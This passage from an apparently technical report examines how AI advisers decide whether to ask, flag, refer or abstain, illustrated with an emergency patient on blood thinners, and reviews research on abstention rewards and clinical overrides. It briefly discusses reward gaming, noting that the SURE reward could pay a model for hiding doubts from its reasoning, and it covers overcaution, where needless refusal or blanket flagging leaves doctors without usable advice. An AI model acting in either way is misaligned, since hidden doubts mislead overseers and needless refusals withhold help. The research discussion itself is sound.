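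*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user will correct the model after it acts. If mistakes are easy to correct, acting first can be better than asking, and the paper's system asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. An emergency doctor can't rely on later correction, because a wrong discharge may be discovered only when the patient collapses at home.

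In a second test, an assistant had to cook for simulated users whose preferences it did not know. The new method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as the new method, but one model needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when using them.

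Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue questions whose answers are more useful in combination. For example, knowing only the name of a blood thinner or only the time of the last dose might not change the advice, but knowing both shows whether the drug is still acting.

### Costs that the sum takes for granted

The figures of 100 and 5 are value judgements. If the loss from a needless admission were 4 instead of 5, admitting everyone would have an expected loss of 3.84 and beat discharging everyone. Asking first would still be best, with an expected loss of 2.22. In this example, the case for asking depends less on the exact losses than the case for either answer does, which is useful when people disagree about them.

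The woman's son changes the costs themselves. The sum charges for an admission only if it turns out to be needless, but a night without his mother is hard on him whether or not she bleeds. Call that harm d. She takes a blood thinner, so admitting her costs 3 + d. Sending her home costs 40, plus something for the danger to him if she collapses. If e is that extra harm, admission is the better choice as long as

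d < 37 + 0.4e

A language model could guess d and e from what people usually write about carers, but it would then be deciding how much this woman's duty to her son should count. It should mention that duty and let her and the people who share the decision judge how much it matters. The model can still help by giving the break-even point. With these figures, and ignoring e, she should stay unless a night without her would be more than a third as bad for the family as a missed bleed. It can also look for a plan that makes the choice less painful, such as finding someone to sit with her son.

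The calculation can recommend asking who is at home only after somebody has put d and e into the costs. Permission is easy to overlook in the same way. If the woman gives the hospital permission to ring her sister, no probability changes, but a new plan becomes possible. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for this by counting authorisation, beliefs and the value of actions among the things an answer can change.

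### Five ways to respond

The choice is wider than answering or staying silent.

| Response | Example for this patient | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional answer | Discharge her if she takes no blood thinners, and admit her if she does | The reader probably knows the missing fact |
| One question | Does she take anything that affects clotting? | Someone can answer now, and the answer could change the advice |
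| Partial answer with a flag | The score supports discharge, but it leaves out her son, who can't stay alone tonight | The model has the fact but has no business setting its weight |
| Referral | A blood specialist should advise on whether to stop the drug | Someone else has the knowledge or the authority |
| Refusal | No advice on this patient | Any answer would do more harm than none |

A conditional answer often takes the least effort, since a doctor who knows the patient's medicines can pick the right branch without replying. But it quickly becomes unwieldy, because three unknown yes-or-no facts already make eight branches. A question is better when the reader doesn't know the fact or might act on the first branch and skip the second.

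Referral is easy to overuse. Using the earlier costs, referring all 1,000 patients to a doctor who would ask about blood thinners is worthwhile only if each referral costs less than 1.85, and the model can ask the same question at a cost of 0.2. Referral makes more sense when the other person can examine the patient or has to approve the plan.

Refusing to answer can be less safe than it looks, because the doctor still has to decide what to do with the patient. If the model declines to comment, the doctor may well add up the Glasgow-Blatchford score by hand and send the woman home, with no warning from the model about what the score leaves out.

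A model can combine these responses, for instance by asking about blood thinners and flagging the son in the same message. A flag can help doctors only if it includes a next step. For this woman, two useful flags would contain the following.

| | Blood thinner | Son |
|---|---|---|
| The feature | She takes a blood thinner | She is the only carer of a disabled son |
| Why it matters | It raises the risk of severe bleeding, and the score has no field for it | He can't stay alone overnight, and could not call for help if she collapsed |
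| Which way it pushes | Towards admission | Both ways |
| What would settle it | The drug, the dose and the time of the last dose | Whether anyone can stay with him tonight |
| Who can decide | The doctor, with a specialist if necessary | The woman, together with the doctor |

The row on direction keeps readers from assuming that every flag is a reason for caution. The last row separates a medical judgement, which the doctor can make, from a decision about the family, which the doctor can't make alone. A general warning that the case may be complex would provide none of the information in the five rows.

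### When no further fact would settle the matter

Some disagreements would remain even if the model had every relevant fact. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga argue in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026) that a legal adviser must be able to report that the law gives no determinate answer, which they call *formal irresolution*. They study the law on genetic material from sea life, where three treaties impose overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties.

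In their example, researchers collect samples both inside a coastal state's waters and beyond them, guided by an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. They put the genetic data in an open repository, and a company later uses the data to develop a product. Nanda and colleagues want an adviser to be able to give three kinds of output about the resulting duties:

- A determinate answer, where the provisions agree. One treaty clearly requires notice before the samples are collected.
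- A set of competing obligations, where they don't. One treaty requires the users of traditional knowledge to share the benefits with the community, but doesn't reach beyond national waters. Another does reach there, but leaves open how the two treaties fit together.
- An admission of incompleteness, where the system may have missed relevant provisions.

Nanda and colleagues mainly argue that the second kind of uncertainty comes from the law, not the model. Neither more training data nor a question to the client would remove it, so such a question has zero value in the earlier sum. If a model picks one reading and presents it as settled, the client can't see that it made an interpretive choice. Nanda and colleagues think the harm falls mainly on small island states and Indigenous communities, who often can't pay a specialist to check the answer.

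Telling a client that the law is unclear can help even when the client has to act anyway. A client who knows that two duties may apply can plan to meet both, or seek a ruling before investing in the product. They wouldn't know to do either if they had heard only one reading.

A more serious difficulty is that the system has to distinguish unsettled law from gaps in what it has retrieved. In a test with 15 legal questions, the best of four language models retrieved only 53% of the relevant provisions. A missing provision could resolve an apparent conflict or open a seemingly settled point to dispute. Nanda and colleagues suggest following the treaties' cross-references to look for gaps, and presenting the output by default as a list of provisions found. They illustrate the three outputs with a single scenario, so it is not yet clear how reliably a system could sort real questions among them.

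The same problem arises when clinical guidelines conflict, as they note. It also resembles the decision about the son, where the model could have every fact about the family and still have no right to decide how much each consideration should count.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

All this assumes that a model will ask when it should, but many don't by default. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into conversations. The model starts with a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can question a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or treatment from a list. Models never asked anything unless the prompt offered that option. Even then, they answered most cases without asking any questions, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered immediately from the same opening facts.

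The results for GPT-3.5 show where the trouble lay:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opening facts only, no questions allowed | 45.6% |
| Free to ask or answer | 42.2% |
| Separate step for deciding whether to ask | 50.2% |
| Whole record from the start | 55.8% |

The model often repeated questions or asked for facts that weren't in the record, and it used information less well in a dialogue than in a paragraph. Removing the repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph added 5.7 points, which put it ahead of the model that asked nothing. The separate step for deciding whether to ask worked better still, closing roughly half the gap between performance with the opening facts and performance with the whole record. In this step, the model gave reasons, rated its confidence on a five-point scale, and repeated this three times before the system decided whether to ask. These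 models are old, but newer work on the value of information supports the finding that a deliberate decision about asking works better than a vague permission to ask.

Choosing the right question is a separate skill. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests it with problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. For example, a model might have to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, without being told how many she started with. The model has to pick the question that would make the problem solvable. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly for 91% of school maths word problems and 98% of those written as equations, but for only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems.

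Weak reasoning does not fully explain why models choose the wrong question. When Li, Kim and Wang counted only the logic puzzles that a model could solve when given all the information, its accuracy at choosing what to ask barely changed. A simple program that searched to a depth of ten steps chose correctly for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems. The tests ended in March 2025, and models have become much better at logic and planning since. Still, where a schema is explicit enough to search, a builder may do better to have ordinary software find the missing field and the language model word the question.

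Better reasoning has not made models more likely to ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve their answers, and little of it to check whether the request was clear. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models that did well on solvable questions abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with essential information missing.

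*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on school maths and common-sense questions, some of them unanswerable. The 83 people in the analysis recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on the others. Modest-sized reasoning models (4 to 32 billion parameters) abstained less reliably than people. These models also had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than versions of the same models without reasoning training.

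These models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but then kept going, sometimes to an answer they had no basis for. Abstention rates also don't distinguish between responses that differ in ways that matter to an adviser's client. Tsvilodub and colleagues count hedging, "I don't know" and a request for clarification alike, so a model could score perfectly on their test without ever asking the woman what medicines she takes.

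## Training a language model to act on what it notices

The usual reasoning training makes language models less likely to abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

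The questions cover six reasons to abstain. This table uses invented examples to show how each reason could arise with the woman who vomited blood.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | On what day will she next bleed? |
| The question assumes something false | When should she restart her insulin? (She has never taken any.) |
| The answer may have changed since training | What does this month's guideline recommend? |
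| The answer depends on personal values | Is a night away from her son worth it? |
| The context lacks a needed detail | What is her risk score? (Nobody has measured her haemoglobin.) |
| The user's intention is unclear | Is she all right? |

Her blood thinners are the closest thing to a missing detail, and how much her duty to her son matters is the closest to a question of values.

The researchers also counted a partial answer with caveats as an abstention. The 20 models they tested varied widely in how well they abstained. Abstention was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer, but close to zero on MediQ, the medical cases described earlier. Size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

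Two of the models were reasoning versions of ordinary models, so comparing them with the originals could isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning versions were 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should, and the drop also appeared in maths and science, which their training had targeted. Letting them reason at greater length improved their accuracy but generally not their abstention.

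Kirichenko and colleagues also measured how each stage of training affected abstention in Tülu 3, an open project that publishes its model after every stage. Training on example answers and on people's preferences improved abstention for most of the six reasons to abstain, though not for missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, and a builder can add one without retraining the model. These models are now old, but the newer frontier models mentioned earlier still answered most questions that lacked essential information.

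### Why a reward for correct answers teaches guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The standard reward for reasoning is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that this reward treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and an abstention earns nothing, so the model gets more reward by always guessing.

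The same holds for the 1,000 invented patients with identical scores, of whom 961 are safe to send home. A model that always outputs "discharge" receives an average reward of 0.961 per patient, while one that stops to ask about blood thinners receives 0 unless the training lets it continue after the reply.

Adding unanswerable questions without changing the reward would not help. Most of the methods below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward r gets the score

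A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Attempts with positive scores become more likely. If a question has no right answer and abstaining earns nothing, every attempt gets 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) changed the reward and then measured the effect of including unanswerable questions in training. Their 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable test questions after the full training, but on only 4.4% when trained without such questions. Including them also lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 67.5% to 57.2%.

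### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues aim to close the detection-to-abstention gap with a method called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model must decide whether a question is answerable before trying to answer it. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark and eats two slices herself, and the model has to work out how many slices remain. It first lists the facts given and the facts it needs. It then checks for gaps, finds that the total number of slices is missing, and writes "UNANSWERABLE". It must then stop reasoning, and it tells the user what is missing. If it had written "ANSWERABLE", it would have gone on to solve the problem.

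Training has two stages. The first is a supervised warm-up on 1,091 example responses in this format, which GPT-5.2 wrote after being given the correct verdict. The warm-up teaches the format but makes the model too cautious. Afterward, one of the two models answered only 76.8% of the questions that had all the necessary information.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with four rewards, which add up:

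| Reward | When the model earns it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The verdict is in the right place, and reasoning stops after "UNANSWERABLE" | 0 or 1 |
| Consistency | The final response matches the verdict, even if the verdict is wrong | 0 or 1 |
| Task | Plus 1 for a correct answer to a complete question or for abstaining on an incomplete one; minus 1 for abstaining on a complete question; otherwise 0 | −1 to 1 |
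| Length | After a failure only: favours shorter responses to incomplete questions and longer ones to complete questions | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The task reward counts only if the response has earned the first two rewards. The consistency reward is the one that directly targets the gap, because the model gets it for doing what its own verdict implies.

Three measures show whether the training works. The *detection rate* is the share of incomplete questions for which the model's reasoning recognises that something is missing. The *overall abstention rate* is the share of those questions for which the model withholds an answer. *Abstention at detection* is the share of detected cases in which it then abstains. Gu and colleagues calculate this by dividing the overall abstention rate by the detection rate. They tested two open models, comparing their method with a prompt to check for missing information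 and with plain reinforcement learning using only the task reward.

| Model and method | Detection | Abstention | Abstention at detection | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 86.8% |
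| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

The gap has nearly disappeared for both models. The format seems to account for most of the improvement, since the DeepSeek model reached 99.1% abstention at detection even without the length reward. It reached 90.0% with the warm-up and the length reward but no verdict at the start. But training also made the DeepSeek model withhold an answer to 7.6% of the complete questions, all of which the original had answered.

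After this training, the Qwen model noticed missing information no more often than it did with a simple prompt, and it still missed more than a quarter of the incomplete questions. Training a model to act on every detection doesn't help with the cases it fails to detect. Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### How sure the model has to be

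The task reward also determines how sure the model must be before abstaining pays. Let q be the chance, on the evidence the model has, that information is missing, and let a be its accuracy when nothing is missing. Abstaining earns 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Answering earns 1 only if the question is complete and the answer is right:

(1 − q)a

Abstaining is better when 2q − 1 > (1 − q)a, which rearranges to

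q > (1 + a) / (2 + a)

The format and consistency rewards don't affect this, because a well-formed, consistent response gets both whether it answers or abstains. The length reward could shift the result very slightly. For a model with 90% accuracy, the threshold for abstaining is 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, so the reward favours answering when the model estimates a 50% chance that something essential is missing.

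That is far too high for the woman in the emergency room. In the earlier illustrative figures, finding a patient on blood thinners avoided 37 units of loss and asking a question added 0.2, so asking was worthwhile if more than about 0.5% of patients would say yes.

A builder can change the penalties. Let w be the penalty for abstaining on a complete question and u the penalty for answering an incomplete one. The threshold becomes

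(a + w) / (a + w + 1 + u)

and at 90% accuracy it moves as follows:

| Penalty for needless abstention (w) | Penalty for unsupported answer (u) | Abstain when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.24 |

To bring the threshold down to 5% while keeping w at 1, the builder would need a u of about 35.

These thresholds describe the behaviour that earns the most reward, but GRPO may not produce it, because dividing by σ cancels much of the difference between a large penalty and a small one. Suppose that four of eight attempts at a complete question answer correctly and four abstain. The correct answers earn 1, and the abstentions earn −1 with w = 1 or −0.5 with w = 0.5. In both cases GRPO turns these rewards into scores of 1 and −1. If the four answers are wrong instead, any penalty, however small, still gives scores of 1 and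 −1, whereas no penalty gives every attempt a score of 0.

So having some penalty should matter much more than its size, and Liang and colleagues found roughly this when they varied it:

| Penalty for needless abstention | Correct on answerable questions | Needless abstentions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

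The first half-point of penalty changed the model a great deal, but adding another half-point had almost no further effect. The model abstained slightly more often on unanswerable questions between the last two rows, although the formula predicts a fall. By the same arithmetic, a u of 35 might have little more effect than a u of 1. A builder who wants a particular threshold could leave out the division by σ or change the mix of training questions.

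The share of unanswerable questions in the training data sets the model's starting assumption about how often information is missing. Liang and colleagues used about 30%, while Tsvilodub and colleagues, whose method is described below, used about 60%. If a clue is four times as common in incomplete cases as in complete ones, a model that had learned the odds from the 30% mix would put the chance of missing information at 63%, and one that had learned them from the 60% mix would put it at 86%. If only 5% of real cases were incomplete, the true figure would be 17%. With a threshold of 0.66, the first model would answer and the second would abstain on identical evidence.

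### Paying for the name of the missing fact

The task reward in Judge-Then-Solve is the same whether an abstaining model identifies the missing fact or just says that the information is insufficient. A doctor needs to know which fact is missing, so Liang and colleagues split the reward for unanswerable questions. The model gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it also correctly explains what is missing, which is the flag in this report's terms. A second small model checks the explanation against a reference.

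Before training, the model abstained on 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and gave a correct explanation for 0.6%. After training, it abstained on 68.1% and gave a correct explanation for 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 52.2% and gave a correct explanation for 46.5%.

The worked examples the model was trained on first contributed more to its correct explanations than the reward for explaining did. It still explained 50.2% correctly without that reward. Without the examples, it abstained almost as often but explained only 8.5% correctly, presumably because it rarely produced a good explanation by chance and so had little to learn from. A builder who wants useful flags should write good examples of them before adjusting the reward.

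Training may not be necessary with a bigger model. A 32-billion-parameter model with five examples in its prompt correctly explained 60.1% of the unanswerable questions. It abstained needlessly 15.0% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the small trained model. On two sets of questions unlike the training questions, the small model abstained about ten points more often than before, but those tests did not cover its explanations.

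### Stopping once the gap is found

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared models with people. They recruited 126 people online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions, some from school maths and some requiring common sense. For each question, they chose "answerable" or "not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or what was missing. People spent longer on questions worth more points towards a bonus than on questions with no stated value.

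As reported earlier, the models often found the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on. The instructions' warning that some questions had no definite answer may have helped people do better than the models, although the models' prompt contained a similar warning. People tended to fill a gap from their own lives, for instance by naming their own country's prime minister when the question didn't specify a country, while models were more likely to make up a typical number and calculate with it.

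The researchers' reward, called SURE, charges the model for reasoning that continues after it has found the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to say that information is missing, the wasted share is

e = (n − k) / n

and the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × e

Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 5 of 20 but abstains only after sentence 20. Its reward is 0.625. Stopping after sentence 6 would have raised the reward to 0.92, while making up an answer at the end would have lowered it to 0.125.

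In four small models, this reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three percentage points. A simpler reward, given only for correct answers and correct abstentions, produced more abstention on a broad mix of questions. On subjective questions and those with false premises, the original 4-billion-parameter models abstained 46% of the time when they should have, compared with 61% after SURE and 73% after the simpler reward. However, the simpler reward also cut accuracy on the answerable questions of those kinds from 64% to 56%, while SURE left it about the same.

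SURE can reward an advisory model for leaving a doubt out of its reasoning. If the reasoning never mentions missing information, e is 0 and a wrong answer earns 0.5, which is more than the model would earn by voicing the doubt early and then answering wrongly. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for a related trick, delaying the first mention of the gap, and found that the models stopped sooner instead. A builder should still check that doubts haven't disappeared from the reasoning, since a doctor or an auditor may rely on them.

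Ordinary software can also stop a model's reasoning, without fine-tuning. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are typical of reasoning about incomplete maths problems. Every 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), their program measures how densely these phrases occur and stops the reasoning if the density exceeds a limit. To set the limit, it finds the highest density in each of a collection of responses to complete questions, then picks a value that only, say, 5% of those responses exceed. If new complete questions resemble the ones used to set the limit, the program will interrupt the reasoning on no more than 5% of them.

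Across 12 models and four sets of maths problems, one version of the program stopped the reasoning on 49% to 75% of incomplete questions and on 3% to 6% of complete ones. Classifiers that read the model's internal activations sometimes caught more incomplete questions, but on two unfamiliar sets of problems they also interrupted 31% to 41% of the complete ones. Counting phrases does not require examples of incomplete questions from the new field. However, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a program that reads only the reasoning cannot find a gap if the reasoning contains no sign of it.

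### Rewards for honest confidence

A different approach is to have the model answer every question but state how likely it is to be right, leaving the user or a separate rule to decide what to do about a low figure. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for misplaced confidence to the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

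y − (c − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, where the reward averages p². An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model gives its confidence as 20%, but loses 0.45 if it gives 90%. Because p² rises with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

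Some other scoring rules lack that second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest guess stated with 20% confidence would lose 0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would lose nothing.

The main experiment used questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one, both or neither of these paragraphs and left irrelevant ones in place. They measured expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The error was 0.37 after standard training and 0.03 with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). Telling a conventionally trained model to think about its uncertainty only reduced the error to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other sets of questions, the error with the new reward was 0.21, well below the 0.46 after standard training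 but still too high for a doctor to rely on the model's stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

For omitted features, the more basic problem is that finding one raises the reward so little. A model that ignored blood thinners could tell each of the 1,000 patients, with 96.1% confidence, that discharge was safe. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its average reward per patient would be 0.961², or 0.9235. A model that took blood thinners into account would state 98% for most patients and 60% for those on the drug, and its average reward would be 0.9304. The difference of 0.0069 equals the variance between the groups given earlier, and noise in training could easily obscure it. Taking the son into account would not increase the reward at all.

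### Problems that look complete

Most of the incomplete questions in these experiments are complete questions with something deleted. Kirichenko and colleagues made maths and science problems unanswerable by removing everything before the final question. The maths problems in the human study lack one necessary number, as in QuestBench. Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs. A model that tries to solve such a problem will usually get stuck because it needs a quantity that isn't there.

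This does not happen with the woman's score, because all nine values are present, they add up to 1, and the guideline gives a recommendation for a score of 1. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a Judge-Then-Solve model accepts a problem about the price of books as answerable because it contains every quantity the calculation needs. By the same test, the model could list the woman's nine values, find none missing, write "ANSWERABLE" and recommend discharge, all consistent with its training.

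The training might even make the model handle such cases worse. A model that has repeatedly lost a point for hesitating over problems that look complete could learn to answer whenever every variable has a value. No result reported here shows this, but the reward is a reason to check for it.

There is some evidence that abstention carries over from one subject to another. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on maths and tested on maths, history, advanced science and MediQ's medical cases, but they report only combined figures, so the improvement on medical cases could be large or nonexistent. Liang and colleagues included ethics and medicine in their training examples. This may help, but good results on those subjects would not show that the skill had transferred from others. Even strong results on MediQ would only partly answer the question, because it is easier to recognise that a short opening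 description is too thin to support a diagnosis than to recognise that a full set of test results omits something relevant, such as the patient's son.

### Paired training cases

One way to train for this directly would be to use sets of matched cases. This is a proposal, with no experimental results behind it. The builder writes each case in three versions that differ in a single fact:

| Version | If the fact is about medicines | If the fact is about family | Target response |
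|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-complete | She takes none | She lives with her husband, and nobody depends on her | Follow the score |
| Decisive extra fact | She takes warfarin | She is the only carer of a disabled son at home | Flag the fact and say what would settle the matter |
| Irrelevant extra fact | She uses drops for dry eyes | She has a grown-up son in another city | Follow the score |

The schema-complete version has to rule out the omissions that the builder already knows about. If the note didn't mention medicines, the model should ask about them, and training it to answer would teach it the wrong habit. The irrelevant fact should resemble the decisive one. A model can distinguish warfarin from a dark red coat just by recognizing that one is a drug, so it learns more from having to distinguish warfarin from eye drops, or one son from the other.

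The model should earn a reward only when it responds correctly to all three versions. If each correct response earned a point instead, a model could score two out of three by never flagging anything or by flagging every medicine. At first the model would rarely get all three right, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. The model would therefore need to train on worked examples beforehand, as Liang and colleagues' results also suggest.

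Judge-Then-Solve's format would need one change, because its verdict is either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE" and the woman's case calls for a recommendation with a flag attached. Before it works out the score, the model could replace the verdict with a list of the facts outside its schema that would change the advice. The consistency reward would then require every fact on the list to appear in the final advice, so a model that listed the son but left him out of the advice would lose the reward. The builder would still need the reward for flagging the decisive fact, because otherwise the model could meet the consistency requirement by leaving the list empty.

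The training cases should include some where a fact changes the decision and others where the same fact doesn't. For instance, if the patient's score is 12, warfarin should no longer trigger a flag about admission, because she would stay in hospital anyway. Without both kinds of case, the model could learn to react to particular words whether or not they affect the decision.

A person has to decide which facts are decisive, because a language model that overlooks carers would write training cases that overlook them too. Doctors can label the medicines, but the builder should ask carers as well as doctors about family duties. If they disagree about how much a duty should count, the model can be trained to flag the duty and let the woman and her doctor decide how much weight to give it.

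Even well-made training cases may only add a few variables to the ones the model checks. A model trained on hundreds of examples about blood thinners and dependants will probably flag both, but may still miss that a patient lives three hours from the nearest hospital. The builder should therefore keep whole kinds of fact, such as distance from care or a patient's refusal of transfusion, out of the training cases and use them only for testing. The tests would also have to count false flags, because a model that flags every unfamiliar sentence would catch those facts too.

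## How people handle cases that a score does not cover

When a model flags the woman's blood thinners, her doctor still has to decide how far to depart from the score. Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1920s, and their results give little reason to expect people to do this well. Liver transplant doctors offer more practical help, because they have spent years working out what to do with patients whose scores are misleading.

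### When people know more than the formula

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviews 136 studies in which people and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as diagnoses, bankruptcies and parole violations. Grove and Meehl counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, people had more information than the formula used.

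Sarbin's 1943 study of college counsellors shows how little extra information could help. The formula used only an aptitude test and school grades to predict students' first-year results. The counsellors had both, along with personality scores, an eight-page form about each student and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

Dawes and colleagues report a similar result from Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated prisoners due for parole. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with success or failure over the next year, where 1 would be a perfect match. A formula that used offence type, number of convictions and number of broken prison rules reached 0.22, which is still poor.

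Part of the explanation may be how people combine facts. Researchers can split a set of judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. According to Dawes and colleagues, only the weighted-sum part correlates with accuracy.

The few exceptions that Dawes and colleagues know of are mostly medical. In one intensive-care study, a specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a standard score. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the examination revealed useful facts that the score lacked, and they point out that a formula could include such facts too. A later version of the score, APACHE-III, predicted which patients would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did.

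### Too many broken legs

Anyone should override the formula for Meehl's professor with the broken leg, but Grove and Meehl warn that people think they have found such a case far too often. When a clinician and a formula make the same prediction, they are right equally often, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and they almost never are. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong. For the 64 studies in which clinicians and formulas were about equally accurate, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that each was right about equally often when they disagreed.

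The argument also lumps together different kinds of disagreement, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. A clinician may depart from a formula because of a special fact. More often, perhaps, the clinician just gives different weights to the facts the formula already uses, and changes those weights from one patient to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician and a formula disagree about 200 yes-or-no predictions:

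| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear special fact | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Different weights for the same facts | 160 | 64 | 96 |
| All disagreements | 200 | 94 | 106 |

This clinician would be right 20 more times than the formula if they overrode it only for the special facts. A researcher who saw only the totals would miss this and advise them never to override it. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding rather than a ban. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clear special facts justify an override, and they called for research on it. Similarly, the emergency doctors in the ExpertTest study were less accurate than most cut-offs on the score but knew something relevant that the score did not include.

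People can also overrate a special fact because they don't check who else has it. Dawes tested this on his colleagues in the University of Oregon's psychology department, which planned to automatically reject applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. He told the admissions committee that the screening was in force, but secretly sent it any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of those applicants highly enough to have a chance of a place. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

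The same check applies to the woman. Her blood thinners are a reason to depart from the average risk for a score of 1 only if most patients with that score don't take them. If most did, the average would already reflect the danger.

### Overrides in offender risk tools

Criminal justice provides more direct evidence, because many risk tools let an assessor change the risk level that the score produces. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adult and young offenders. It measures accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), another name for the AUROC used to judge detectors of unusual inputs. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with a tie counting as half.

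In the studies that separately analysed offenders whose risk levels were overridden, the AUC was 0.674 for the original levels and 0.593 for the new ones. Given 100 pairs of one offender who reoffended and one who did not, the original levels would put about 67 pairs in the right order and the new levels about 59. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.638 to 0.711 and 0.540 to 0.646, overlap slightly.

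Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors had overridden the tool's risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones.

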